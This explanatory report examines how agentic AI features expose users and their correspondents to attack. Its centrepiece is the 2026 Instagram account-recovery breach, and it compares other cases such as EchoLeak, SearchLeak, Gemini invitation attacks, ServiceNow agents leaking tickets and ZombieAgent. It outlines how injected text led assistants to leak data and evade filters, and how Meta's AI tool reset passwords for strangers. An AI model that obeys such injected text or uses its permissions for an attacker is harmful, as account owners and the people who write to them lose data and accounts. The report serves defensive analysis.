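# What firms owe users exposed to attack by AI features they never chose

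## How can an AI feature expose someone who never chose to use it?

In the past few years, firms have added AI assistants to services people already used, such as email, office software and social networks. The early assistants mostly answered questions, but many newer ones can also search a mailbox, open files, send a message or change account settings. An agentic feature is a part of a service in which an AI model can read data and take actions like these. Its deployer is the firm that adds it to a service the firm runs, whether or not that firm built the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses the related term "AI agents" for systems that pursue complex goals on their own with only limited human oversight. An agentic feature can be simpler, such as a mail assistant that summarises messages and sends a reply on request.

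Security engineers say that such a feature enlarges a system's attack surface. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *attack surface* in its glossary as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Almost any new feature, even a button for uploading photographs, adds a little to it. Agentic features do so in a less familiar way, because they make ordinary written text a point of entry.

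### How text comes to work as a command

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that an AI model treats as instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the assistant, and indirect when the text is in an email, web page or file that the model reads for someone else. Microsoft classifies attacks on its Copilot assistant the same way. The difference matters for responsibility because the user in an indirect attack is usually the victim, who has asked for something harmless. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

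Stopping a model from obeying strangers is harder than stopping SQL injection, an attack that looks similar, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a command on the database behind it. Programmers solved that problem years ago by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database could never run the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this remedy has no equivalent in a language model. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a likely next token. Nothing in that calculation separates instructions from data.

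Developers label each piece of text with its source and train models to give the labels weight. But this training only makes a model tend to respect the labels, whereas a database can enforce the separation between instructions and data. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak that tendency can be. They trained detectors to identify a passage's source label from a model's internal activity, using identical passages under different labels. When a text's style suggested one source and its label another, the detectors mostly followed the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate ranged from 2% where this confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest. These rates come from laboratory tests, and cruder attacks were much less successful. In a separate test, ordinary injections succeeded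 at most 2% of the time against all but one of the models.

So the flaw can become rarer without going away. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove it. For *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Boero (2026) interviewed five security experts at a French industry conference in October, who said that even the best models could not yet resist attacks that exploit it.

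An attacker who can steer a model gains little if the model can only produce text. The danger comes from what else the model has permission to do. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a company that rented out time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, would write debugging output to any file a user named. The engineers later gave the compiler permission to write in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

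The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but Hardy says it "became wrong" when they added the new permission. Something similar can happen to a mailbox. For decades, a mail service could safely accept messages from anybody because a message did nothing until a person acted on it. That stops being safe once the service adds an AI feature that can act on the messages it reads. Hardy could repair his compiler by tying each grant of authority to the file it was meant for, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers must limit what the deputy can do.

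### An email assistant, before and after launch

Suppose Ana has used the same mail service for ten years. Her mailbox holds bank statements, emails about a tenancy dispute and several hundred letters from her brother. An attacker who wants any of this can steal her password or her unlocked phone, trick her into sending him something, break into the mail company, or target the people she writes to. Sending her a message gets him nothing unless she does something with it.

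The mail company switches on an assistant with the same powers as Email-Bot, an imaginary product in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). That paper proposes a limit on how many risky powers an unsupervised agent may combine. The assistant reads new mail to summarise it, reads old mail for context, and sends replies. This opens several new routes of attack and closes none of the old ones.

In the simplest attack, a stranger's message may cause the assistant that processes it to search the mailbox and send what it finds to an outside address. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to deal with her overnight mail, and the agent ends up sharing her bank statements with the sender of one of the messages. Ana could be exposed without making such a broad request. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) explains that Microsoft's office software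 indexes the text of incoming mail and makes it available to Copilot for answering later questions. On a service built like that, a hostile message Ana had never opened could reach the assistant when she asked about something else.

An attacker could also use Ana's identity. Microsoft (2025) lists "performing unintended actions using the user's credentials" among the possible effects of indirect injection. In Ana's case, that could mean fraudulent messages to her brother and her landlord from her real address, with no forged sender for a filter to catch.

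Taking away the feature's power to send email would help, but two routes would remain. The first is through the summaries. Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, reports that researchers at the security firm Permiso could get text planted in an email to reappear inside a Copilot summary, for instance as a false security alert. They were most struck by how much more convincing the text looked there. Ana may have learned to distrust strange emails, but she has had no reason to distrust her own mail company's summary of them. The second route is any other channel by which data can leave, since email is only the most obvious one. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, discusses a Copilot flaw that Microsoft had by then fixed, and argues that the same problem appears wherever a system combines private data,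 text from untrusted sources and a way for data to leave.

An attack that works in a demonstration may fail against the finished product, because the company may filter incoming messages or make the assistant ask before it sends anything. Still, attackers have started to try. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique in significant numbers. Eleven months later the security firm Barracuda analysed real phishing emails that carried one lure for the human reader and another for the reader's AI assistant, though Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, notes that the firm did not say how widespread the campaign was. Microsoft then reported that its mail filter had caught almost 10,000 prompt injections in four weeks, according to Touil (2026), in *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks*. That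 figure counts only messages the filter stopped, so it is good evidence of attempts but doesn't show whether any attacks caused losses. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three new attack methods in December.

### Who had a choice

Ana did not ask for the assistant, and whether she could have refused it depends on how the company deployed it. Under opt-in deployment, the feature stays off until the user turns it on. OpenAI takes roughly this approach when linking ChatGPT to a user's other apps. The user makes the connection, and OpenAI explains at that point what data it opens up and what could go wrong. Under default-on deployment, the feature is on unless the user finds the setting and turns it off. A deployment is unavoidable when the affected person has no setting that removes the exposure.

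The same feature can fall under different headings for different people. Suppose Ana's mail company behaves impeccably and makes its assistant opt-in, and Ana opts in. The assistant can now access the messages her brother sends her. Nobody asked him, and no setting in his own account can prevent it, so a feature that is opt-in for Ana is unavoidable for him. When a firm says its feature is optional for users, we still need to know who else the feature can reach.

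Four groups of people are worth separating, because an off switch does very different things for them.

Ana, in the original story, represents users for whom the firm switched the feature on. An off switch helps her as long as it stops the assistant from reading her mail and doesn't just hide the button. She is at risk from the launch until she uses the switch, which she won't do if she never hears about it.

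Employees are in a more awkward position when an administrator has accepted the feature for the whole workplace. OpenAI, for example, lets organisations decide which features the people in their workspaces may use. Some administrators will let staff turn the feature off for themselves and others won't. Even if an employee turns off her own assistant, a memo she sent to forty colleagues remains in their mailboxes, where other assistants may be running. It seems right that sales figures belong to the employer, who is entitled to decide how much risk to take with them, but this is less clear for a sick note or a complaint about a manager.

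An AI feature can expose people who never use it if it has access to their accounts and a stranger can talk to it. Suppose Ana's social network gives its support desk an assistant that can reset passwords. An attacker opens a chat and claims to be Ana. He may use direct prompt injection, or a plausible story may be enough. Either way, the assistant is a confused deputy, because it uses its power to reset Ana's password, which it was given for her benefit, to help someone else. Ana takes no part in the conversation, and turning off every AI setting in her account wouldn't disable the assistant, because it belongs to the company's side of the service. The Instagram breach, which came after Meta let an AI tool handle account recovery, involved people in this position.

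People who email a user can't turn the feature off either, though their messages sit in that user's mailbox. Ana's brother may use another mail service and have no contract with hers. An attacker could still leak his emails from her mailbox or send him a convincing scam from her real address. Meta's list of possible attacks includes phishing messages to the target's friends.

His letters were already at some risk, because Ana could have forwarded them or picked a weak password, and anyone who writes to another person takes that chance. But he knew Ana, and could judge how careful she was and write accordingly. The assistant adds a risk that comes from a decision by a company he has no dealings with. Where the assistant is on by default, that risk reaches the correspondents of everyone on the service at about the same time.

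### Deployers and providers in the EU AI Act

"Deployer" has so far meant the firm that adds an AI feature to a service it runs. The European Union's AI Act uses the word differently, and the two senses are easy to mix up. The Act gives duties to several kinds of "operator"; *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six of them. Two matter here. In the text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 3*, a deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. A provider is one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. (These are the definitions as they stood in May 2026, before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July.)

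Under these definitions, Ana's mail company looks first of all like a provider, because it built an assistant and offers it under its own name. It would still be a provider if the underlying model came from another firm. Under the Act, anyone who integrates a model into a system is a "downstream provider", even if the model is their own. If Ana's employer adopts the assistant for its staff, the employer is a deployer. Ana is not a deployer when she uses it at home, because her use is personal.

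By contrast, a social network that buys a finished assistant from a vendor and runs it on its support desk under the vendor's name is a deployer, because it is using an AI system under its authority. If the network builds the assistant itself, it is probably both a provider and a deployer, since "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". A firm that deploys an AI feature in the everyday sense may therefore be a provider, a deployer or both under the Act, depending on who built the feature, whose name it carries and who uses it.

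The labels determine each firm's legal duties, but they do not always reflect what each firm knows. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the makers of general-purpose models usually have the most technical expertise, while the firms that build and run systems on top of them know the setting better. Some risks arise only when a model is combined with particular tools in a particular setting, and the model's maker cannot fully anticipate them. In Ana's case, the firm that chose to connect a model to her mailbox and let it send email is best placed to see what that combination makes possible.

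## What happened when Meta let an AI tool handle Instagram account recovery?

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI support tool to reset the passwords. Like Ana in the support-desk example, the owners could be attacked even if they had never used the tool, because Meta, which owns Instagram, had connected it to their accounts.

### From the preview to the breach notices

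In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), posted on 4 December, Meta conceded that its support "hasn't always met expectations". It was testing an AI assistant on Facebook that could help people recover accounts and change settings, and was considering it for its other apps. Meta also encouraged users to turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code or security key, besides the password.

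*Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) announced the assistant's rollout on 19 March. The assistant could now act as well as advise. Its listed tasks included resetting passwords, immediately on Facebook and "in the future" on Instagram. Further down, Meta added that it had begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to either network, starting with "select cases" in the US and Canada, but didn't explain which cases. Little in the post suggested to Instagram users that a stranger might soon get the assistant to reset their passwords.

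She might even have felt safer. In the same post, Meta described AI that had prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile. That AI belonged to a set of enforcement systems, then in early tests, that were separate from the support feature. *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the 404 Media article that broke the story of the breach, treated the example as a claim about the support feature, in a passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*. That is a little unfair to Meta, but Meta chose to announce the two together, under a title that promised more safety.

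Misuse began about four weeks later. Meta's filing with the state of Maine, published among the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Press accounts differ on when hackers found the flaw. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) gives May, but a photo caption on the article gives March. Meta's date is more reliable because only Meta can see when the suspicious resets started.

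Someone who asked Meta's AI tool for help could have it send a password-reset link to an email address that didn't belong to the Instagram account. Whoever controlled that address could then choose a new password.

Krebs (2026), a journalist who covers computer crime, reports that word of the method began to spread on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May. That weekend, pro-Iranian images appeared on the dormant Obama White House account and the account of the Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant. Meta discovered the flaw the same day the method became widely known, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company learned of it from the public commotion after its own monitoring had missed it for 44 days.

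Meta disabled the tool that day and cancelled the outstanding reset links, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. It also put the affected accounts behind a security check that even their real owners had to pass. Meta notified Maine on 5 June too. The Maine form gives 19 June as the date for notifying users, nearly three weeks after the discovery. However, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports that some people had received password-reset messages before then.

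### How many people, and what the attackers could reach

Meta told Maine that the total was 20,225 people, 30 of them in that state, and told Nebraska about 37 more. It counted people without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose account an intruder had probably entered. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from rightful owners using the tool as intended. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* applies the same caveat to the national filing's total. The newsletter *this week in security* wrote of "at least" 20,225 people, which treats Meta's upper bound as a lower bound.

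That figure is an upper bound on something fairly narrow, however. According to internal Meta documents seen by Isaac and Tan, about 34,000 accounts were affected, and attackers breached 20,000 of them. For the other 14,000, the tool probably reset the passwords but two-factor authentication kept the intruder out, though the reporters don't confirm this. If so, those owners kept their accounts, but a stranger had still changed their passwords.

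Neither figure includes the people who had written to the victims, although Meta's list of what an intruder could reach includes direct messages. The list also includes email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, photos, videos, stories, profile details, activity records, and any connected accounts and linked services. Meta wrote that it was "unaware" of what information, if any, the intruders had accessed, which does not assure the owners that nobody read their messages.

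Attackers took and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts, according to documents that Isaac and Tan saw. Short usernames are valuable, and Krebs reports that hackers boasted the ones they had seized would resell for more than half a million dollars. Other intruders posted under the account owners' names, including messages on the Space Force official's account that compared the war in Iran to Vietnam.

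Meta wrote that an intruder could log in after the reset only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers who published a video of the method also told their followers that it failed on accounts with a second login step, and they had no obvious reason to understate what it could do. But Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, said she had lost a second account, with a four-letter name, despite having two-factor authentication on. The thief may have used another method. One case isn't enough to overturn what both Meta and the hackers said, but Meta's letter doesn't explain hers.

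Wong also said that this happened after Meta had announced a fix. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* also describes new reports of lost accounts on Tuesday 2 June, a day after Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the problem fixed. People on Telegram claimed that Meta had only removed a button and left the underlying route open. Some of these reports may have resulted from the repair itself. Stone had warned that users might get password-reset notices as Meta secured their accounts, and to the owner a forced reset looks much like a theft. But a reset wouldn't explain a stolen username, so the date the attacks stopped is less certain than it appears from Meta's letter.

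### Did the AI fail, or the code around it?

Meta told Nebraska that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that "a bug in a separate code path" stopped the system from properly comparing the address a person typed with the one on file. Stone also told Isaac and Tan that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent wasn't the cause.

Account recovery can be divided into a front end that collects requests and a back end that decides whether to grant them. Instagram's front end was a chatbot. But if the back end didn't check the address, the attacker could have got the same link by making the same request through an ordinary web form. On this view, Meta needs to repair the check, and the episode is not an argument against letting language models talk to customers.

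The attackers don't seem to have tricked the model. Willison (2026) thought the attack barely counted as prompt injection, since they had simply asked. Even a model with perfect resistance to injection might have forwarded the request if its designers had told it to collect an address and leave the checking to other software. A working check would have stopped the attack even if the model was easy to manipulate.

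Even so, Meta's explanation doesn't rule out the AI feature as the source of the exposure. In its letter, Meta lists disabling the AI tool among its immediate measures, "removing the vulnerable code path from production". If turning off the tool took the faulty path out of service, then the tool had made that path available to attackers. The bug may well have been in a separate piece of software, but owners were exposed to it because Meta had launched the feature. It would be different if the same bug had been in Instagram's ordinary reset form for years, but Meta doesn't claim that it was.

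Critics blamed the powers Meta gave the tool. Willison complained that Meta had connected its support system to a chatbot that could "fast-forward" through the whole recovery process. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls" (*How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*, Inside Retail). This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy problem. Meta had published its own Rule of Two for unsupervised agents the year before.

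The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a missing access control and a failed back-end check could be the same few lines of code. They still disagree about whether Meta built an adequate barrier that then broke, or never built an adequate one.

One discrepancy between their versions could help settle this. Meta says that a reset link went to an address with no connection to the account. Reporters who saw the hackers' demonstrations, including MacRumors in *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), say that the assistant first changed the address on the account. If it could do that, comparing the attacker's address with the account record afterwards would have caught nobody, because the attacker's address would already be there. The bug Meta describes would then be only part of the problem. The larger part would be that the tool could change the address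 without proof of ownership, which it should not have been able to do. Meta's letter doesn't address this version of events.

Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, goes further than either side. He expects that Meta has blocked this particular tactic, but thinks there are many others and nobody can block them as a class. He also thinks chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this kind of work. This seems slightly wrong as a diagnosis of the breach, because a much simpler program with the same permissions and the same missing check would have failed in the same way.

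It is harder to dismiss as a warning about any relaunch. Many people need account recovery because they have lost access to the email address on file, and requiring a strict match to that address will turn them away. If a language model instead decides from the conversation whether the person asking is the owner, attackers will mainly exploit its tendency to accept plausible stories. It is safer to require proof that the model can't waive. Meta already had one possible option, the optional selfie video that it had added to account recovery by December 2025.

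Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that human support staff fall for plausible stories too. The comparison is fair, because a human help desk would also have made mistakes. The difference is mostly scale. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) points out that an employee who approves one fraudulent request has made one mistake, whereas an automated system will repeat it around the clock for anyone who learns how to exploit it. Meta had advertised replies in under five seconds, a speed that helps an owner locked out at midnight but also helps a thief with a list of short usernames.

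Some commentators point to staff cuts at Meta as the cause instead. The company had recently laid off more than 8,000 people, and Android Authority mentions unconfirmed reports that Instagram's trust and safety division had shrunk by 60%. Fewer reviewers might well miss more bugs, but nobody has shown that the cuts contributed to this one.

### The people the tool was meant to help

Meta had good reasons to change how recovery worked. A security blog that Krebs quotes describes locked-out owners spending weeks going back and forth with an automated ticketing system. *Meta Platforms Sued Over ‘Repeated Failure’ to Protect Facebook Accounts* recounts that state attorneys general had written to the company about the "utter panic" of people who had lost Facebook accounts to hackers, and had urged it to spend more on helping them. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Hit With Class Action Over Spate of Hacked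 Accounts* (2024) reports a proposed class action that accused Meta of failing both to prevent hackers from taking over tens of thousands of accounts and to help users get them back.

So leaving recovery as it was would also have harmed people, because the owner of a stolen account goes on being harmed until she gets it back. The plaintiff in that lawsuit alleged that hackers had used stolen accounts to solicit the owners' friends and relatives. Stricter proof of identity keeps out more thieves but also more owners who have lost their phone or their old email address. Every recovery system faces this trade-off, since it exists to let in people who can't log in the normal way.

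Meta's main evidence that AI improved account recovery is a rise of more than 30% in the success rate of recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada during 2025. Isaac and Tan report that after the breach, the company credited a 30% increase in recoveries to its new automated "agents". But when Meta first published the figure, in December 2025, it credited a broader set of changes, including clearer recovery options, better recognition of familiar devices and simpler verification. The support assistant was still in testing at the time. The figure is also relative, and Meta gave no starting point, so the share of hacked owners who recovered their accounts could have risen from 30% to 39% or from 60% to 78%. AI may well have improved recovery, but this figure is very weak evidence about the tool that failed.

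Any Instagram user may be locked out one day, so the people at risk also stood to gain from quicker recovery. But letting the tool send their reset links to unverified addresses did nothing to help them, so the case does not show that helping owners required exposing them to attack.

Some victims whose accounts were taken then ran into the problem the assistant was supposed to solve. 404 Media reported that users could find no way to reach a human. Wong told Reuters that she recovered one of her accounts within about ten minutes, but she is a well-known security researcher and former Meta employee, so her experience is probably not typical.

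### Since June

The breach did little to slow Meta's plans for AI support. According to documents that Isaac and Tan saw, the company decided to "leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, a chat for Instagram users who had forgotten their passwords. In August, Meta (2026) expanded access to a different assistant, which answers questions from outside software developers, and planned to offer it to all such developers by mid-September.

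Meta told Nebraska that it would repair the address check before relaunching the recovery tool, and that it was reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a relaunch or of the review's results. There was also no public sign of a regulatory inquiry, a lawsuit or compensation for account owners, though regulators can investigate for months before announcing anything. According to the Maine form, Meta offered no identity-theft protection. In its letter of 5 June, the company promised to notify the affected users and recommend that they review their security settings and turn on two-factor authentication.

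## How often have other AI rollouts opened new routes to users' data?

AI rollouts have opened new routes to users' data many times, but nobody knows what share of all rollouts have done so. Since the start of 2025, researchers and attackers have found new routes to private data through AI features from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Salesloft. After the Instagram breach, Meta told regulators the number of accounts that intruders had probably entered. Most of the other cases have no such count, often because they have no known victims.

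### Weaknesses that researchers found first

Several of these cases concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Employers buy it for their staff, and it can search any mail, calendars and files that the employee using it has permission to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak, which meant that one hostile email could cause Copilot to leak private data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). There was no evidence of malicious use, and customers didn't need to do anything to get the patch, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

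Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack on Copilot evaded two of Microsoft's defenses, a classifier built to catch injected instructions and the removal of links.

In June 2026 the security firm Varonis published another route into the same product. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how a victim who clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address could set off a Copilot search of her mail and files, with the results going to the attacker. Emails often contain login codes and password-reset links, so the attacker could also have taken over her accounts on other services. The attack combined three weaknesses. Two were types of web bug that programmers have known about for over a decade, but Varonis argues that an attacker could not have exploited them here without the third, which came from the AI feature.

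Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but the numerical scores were more moderate. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) lists 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June and that nobody had observed a real attack. Varonis doesn't say when it first told Microsoft, so it isn't clear how long the fix took.

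Such a repair closes one path but may leave others open. Varonis had already used the same AI weakness against the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that it also worked in the enterprise version. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes another Copilot flaw, since patched, that the firm revealed in August 2026. The three methods mentioned earlier followed in December. Writing for Google in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

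Google's assistant, Gemini, had a similar weakness. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that an attacker could send a user an email, calendar invitation or shared document and wait for her to ask Gemini about her messages, meetings or files. In 14 demonstrations, all on their own accounts, they extracted emails, deleted calendar events, streamed video of the user and opened the windows of an apartment. They reported this to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although they had worked on its live product.

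ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests and other internal work. Its AI agents can send one another requests for help. The security firm AppOmni found that, by default, agents published to the same channel joined the same team and could find each other. AppOmni ran a test with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. A user who couldn't open a confidential ticket planted text in a ticket of his own. When an administrator's agent later read that text, the agents copied the confidential ticket's contents to where the user could see them.

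ServiceNow replied that its agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, also told The Hacker News (2025) that it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings, but added that these settings are easy to overlook. Administrators can separate the agents or require a person to approve each sensitive action, but only if they know these protections are needed.

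ServiceNow treated another of Costello's findings very differently. An add-on for AI agents had let an outsider who knew a user's email address act as that user, without the password or second factor. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, according to the advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. Customers who ran the software on their own machines had to install the update themselves.

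By contrast, users linked their own accounts to ChatGPT's connectors, which let it read from services such as Gmail or Google Drive. In January 2026, the security firm Radware published *ZombieAgent*, which describes flaws that could let hidden commands make ChatGPT leak data and give an attacker lasting access. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, OpenAI had moved connectors out of beta in December 2025 and patched the flaws on December 16.

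These users chose to link a mailbox, but ChatGPT's memory, which can store sensitive information about them, was on unless they turned it off. The people who had written to them, like Ana's brother, made no choice.

### Losses that occurred

Drift is a chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to customers. Its owner, Salesloft, markets it as an AI product. Many companies connected Drift to their Salesforce customer databases, and it held the access tokens for those connections, which are digital keys that let one program into another without a password. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

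The thieves used the Drift keys from 8 to 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves exported large volumes of customer data and then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. They also got into the email of a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, all linked to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift keys on 20 August. A Google analyst said over 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. That figure doesn't include those organisations' customers, whose contact details and support requests were in the databases and who had no say in whether a company used Drift.

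The Drift breach only partly belongs in this comparison. The thieves didn't have to deceive the chatbot, and a chat tool without AI would have exposed the same records if it had held the same access keys. Still, a customer service assistant is much more useful if it can see customers' records, so firms that add one have a strong reason to give it access.

Google's Gemini AI service gave extra power to API keys that were already public. An API key is a string of characters that a website includes when it uses a Google service such as Maps, mainly so that Google knows which project to bill. For over a decade Google told developers that these keys were not secret. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon showed that enabling Gemini for a project could make the project's old keys work for Gemini too. Google didn't warn the owners. Anyone who found such a key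 could read files stored through Gemini or run up the owner's bill. Leon's firm, Truffle Security, found 2,863 live keys of this kind in a public web archive. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google itself.

Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays reports of a $10,000 bill at a small Canadian business, $82,000 in charges within 48 hours, and one bill of $1 million. These losses are self-reported, and some of the stolen keys may have been meant for Gemini from the start, which would make those thefts more ordinary. Attackers likely used the weakness, but it isn't clear how much of the losses it caused.

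### The cases side by side

| Rollout | Could the people exposed refuse? | What an attacker could reach | Known misuse | Number affected | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak (2025) | Their employer decided | Any data Copilot was drawing on | None | No known victims | About four months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: SearchLeak (2026) | Their employer decided | Mail, login codes, calendar, company files | None | No known victims | Patched in early June 2026; date of report not public |
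| Gemini and calendar invitations (2025) | Yes, by not using the assistant | Mail, calendar, location, video, home devices | None; tests on the researchers' own accounts | No known victims | About four months |
| ServiceNow agent defaults (2025) | Administrators could change the settings | Company records, outgoing email, user permissions | None; researcher's test | No known victims | No repair; ServiceNow clarified its documentation |
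| ChatGPT connectors: ZombieAgent (2026) | Yes, because users linked the accounts; their correspondents couldn't | Data in the linked accounts | None reported; researchers' demonstration | No known victims | Patched on 16 December 2025 |
| Salesloft Drift (2025) | Companies could; their customers couldn't | Customer records, stored passwords, a few mailboxes | Yes, theft on a large scale | Over 700 organisations, potentially | 12 days after the thefts began |
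| Google API keys (2025–26) | Owners could restrict their keys, but got no warning | Files stored through Gemini; the owner's account balance | Probably, from owners' reports | 2,863 live keys found; victims unknown | Three weeks to the first restrictions, seven months to a general repair |

The five cases with no known victims all involved prompt injection. In the two with losses, attackers used a working key and did not need to fool a model. The Instagram case is similar, because the attackers only had to ask for a reset link. A firm that guarded only against prompt injection would have prevented none of the known losses.

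There are two plausible explanations for why the known misuse involves keys rather than injected instructions. Thieves may prefer stolen keys because they work reliably, while injected instructions often fail. Thefts with keys may also be easier to notice. Larsen and colleagues could trace the Drift thieves through Salesforce's logs even though the thieves had tried to remove the evidence, and the owner of an abused Gemini key eventually gets a bill. An assistant searching a mailbox on an attacker's instructions looks much like one searching it for its owner. Varonis, which sells a product to security teams, says they find such attacks extremely hard to detect, and the claim is reasonable despite its commercial interest. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, so "no known misuse" is decent evidence that there was no mass theft, but smaller thefts could easily have gone unnoticed.

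There is no sign in the table that opt-in features are better built. Researchers found the same general weakness in ChatGPT's connectors, which users chose, and in Copilot, which most users didn't choose. Making a feature opt-in limits who is exposed to a flaw, which may matter a great deal, but seven cases are far too few to measure that effect.

How quickly a firm fixes a flaw seems to depend heavily on whether it accepts that something is wrong. ServiceNow fixed one of AppOmni's findings within a week but left the other in place because it regarded the defaults as a feature. Google also told Truffle Security at first that its API keys were behaving as intended. It reclassified the report as a bug a week later, after Leon showed that Google's own websites were affected. A customer who reported the same problem without such an embarrassing example might have waited longer.

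### Attacks found in the wild

Case reports show that an attack can work, but not how often anyone tries it. Two groups published measurements in April 2026, both based on Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. Articles about prompt injection may quote the same phrases, so they sorted the matches into groups and reviewed them, largely by hand. They confirmed about half of the 31,206 candidates, leaving 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Some of these came from two other search services that they had queried specifically for such phrases. In Common Crawl alone, they found 9,676 pages with injections, or about eight in every million.

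Most of the injections were meant to keep AI systems away from a site's content, identify bots, or improve somebody's reputation, rather than to steal anything. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections in 5,200 trials on 13 models. Smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. With the page's structure intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Ye and colleagues' laboratory attacks reached 70% in the worst conditions, so many of the injections on the open web are probably crude by comparison.

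On these figures, an assistant that read webpages at random would obey fewer than one detectable injection per million pages. That should only partly reassure Ana, because an attacker who wants her bank statements can put an injection in an email to her instead of waiting for her assistant to visit his page. A search for known phrases also misses injections that are worded differently.

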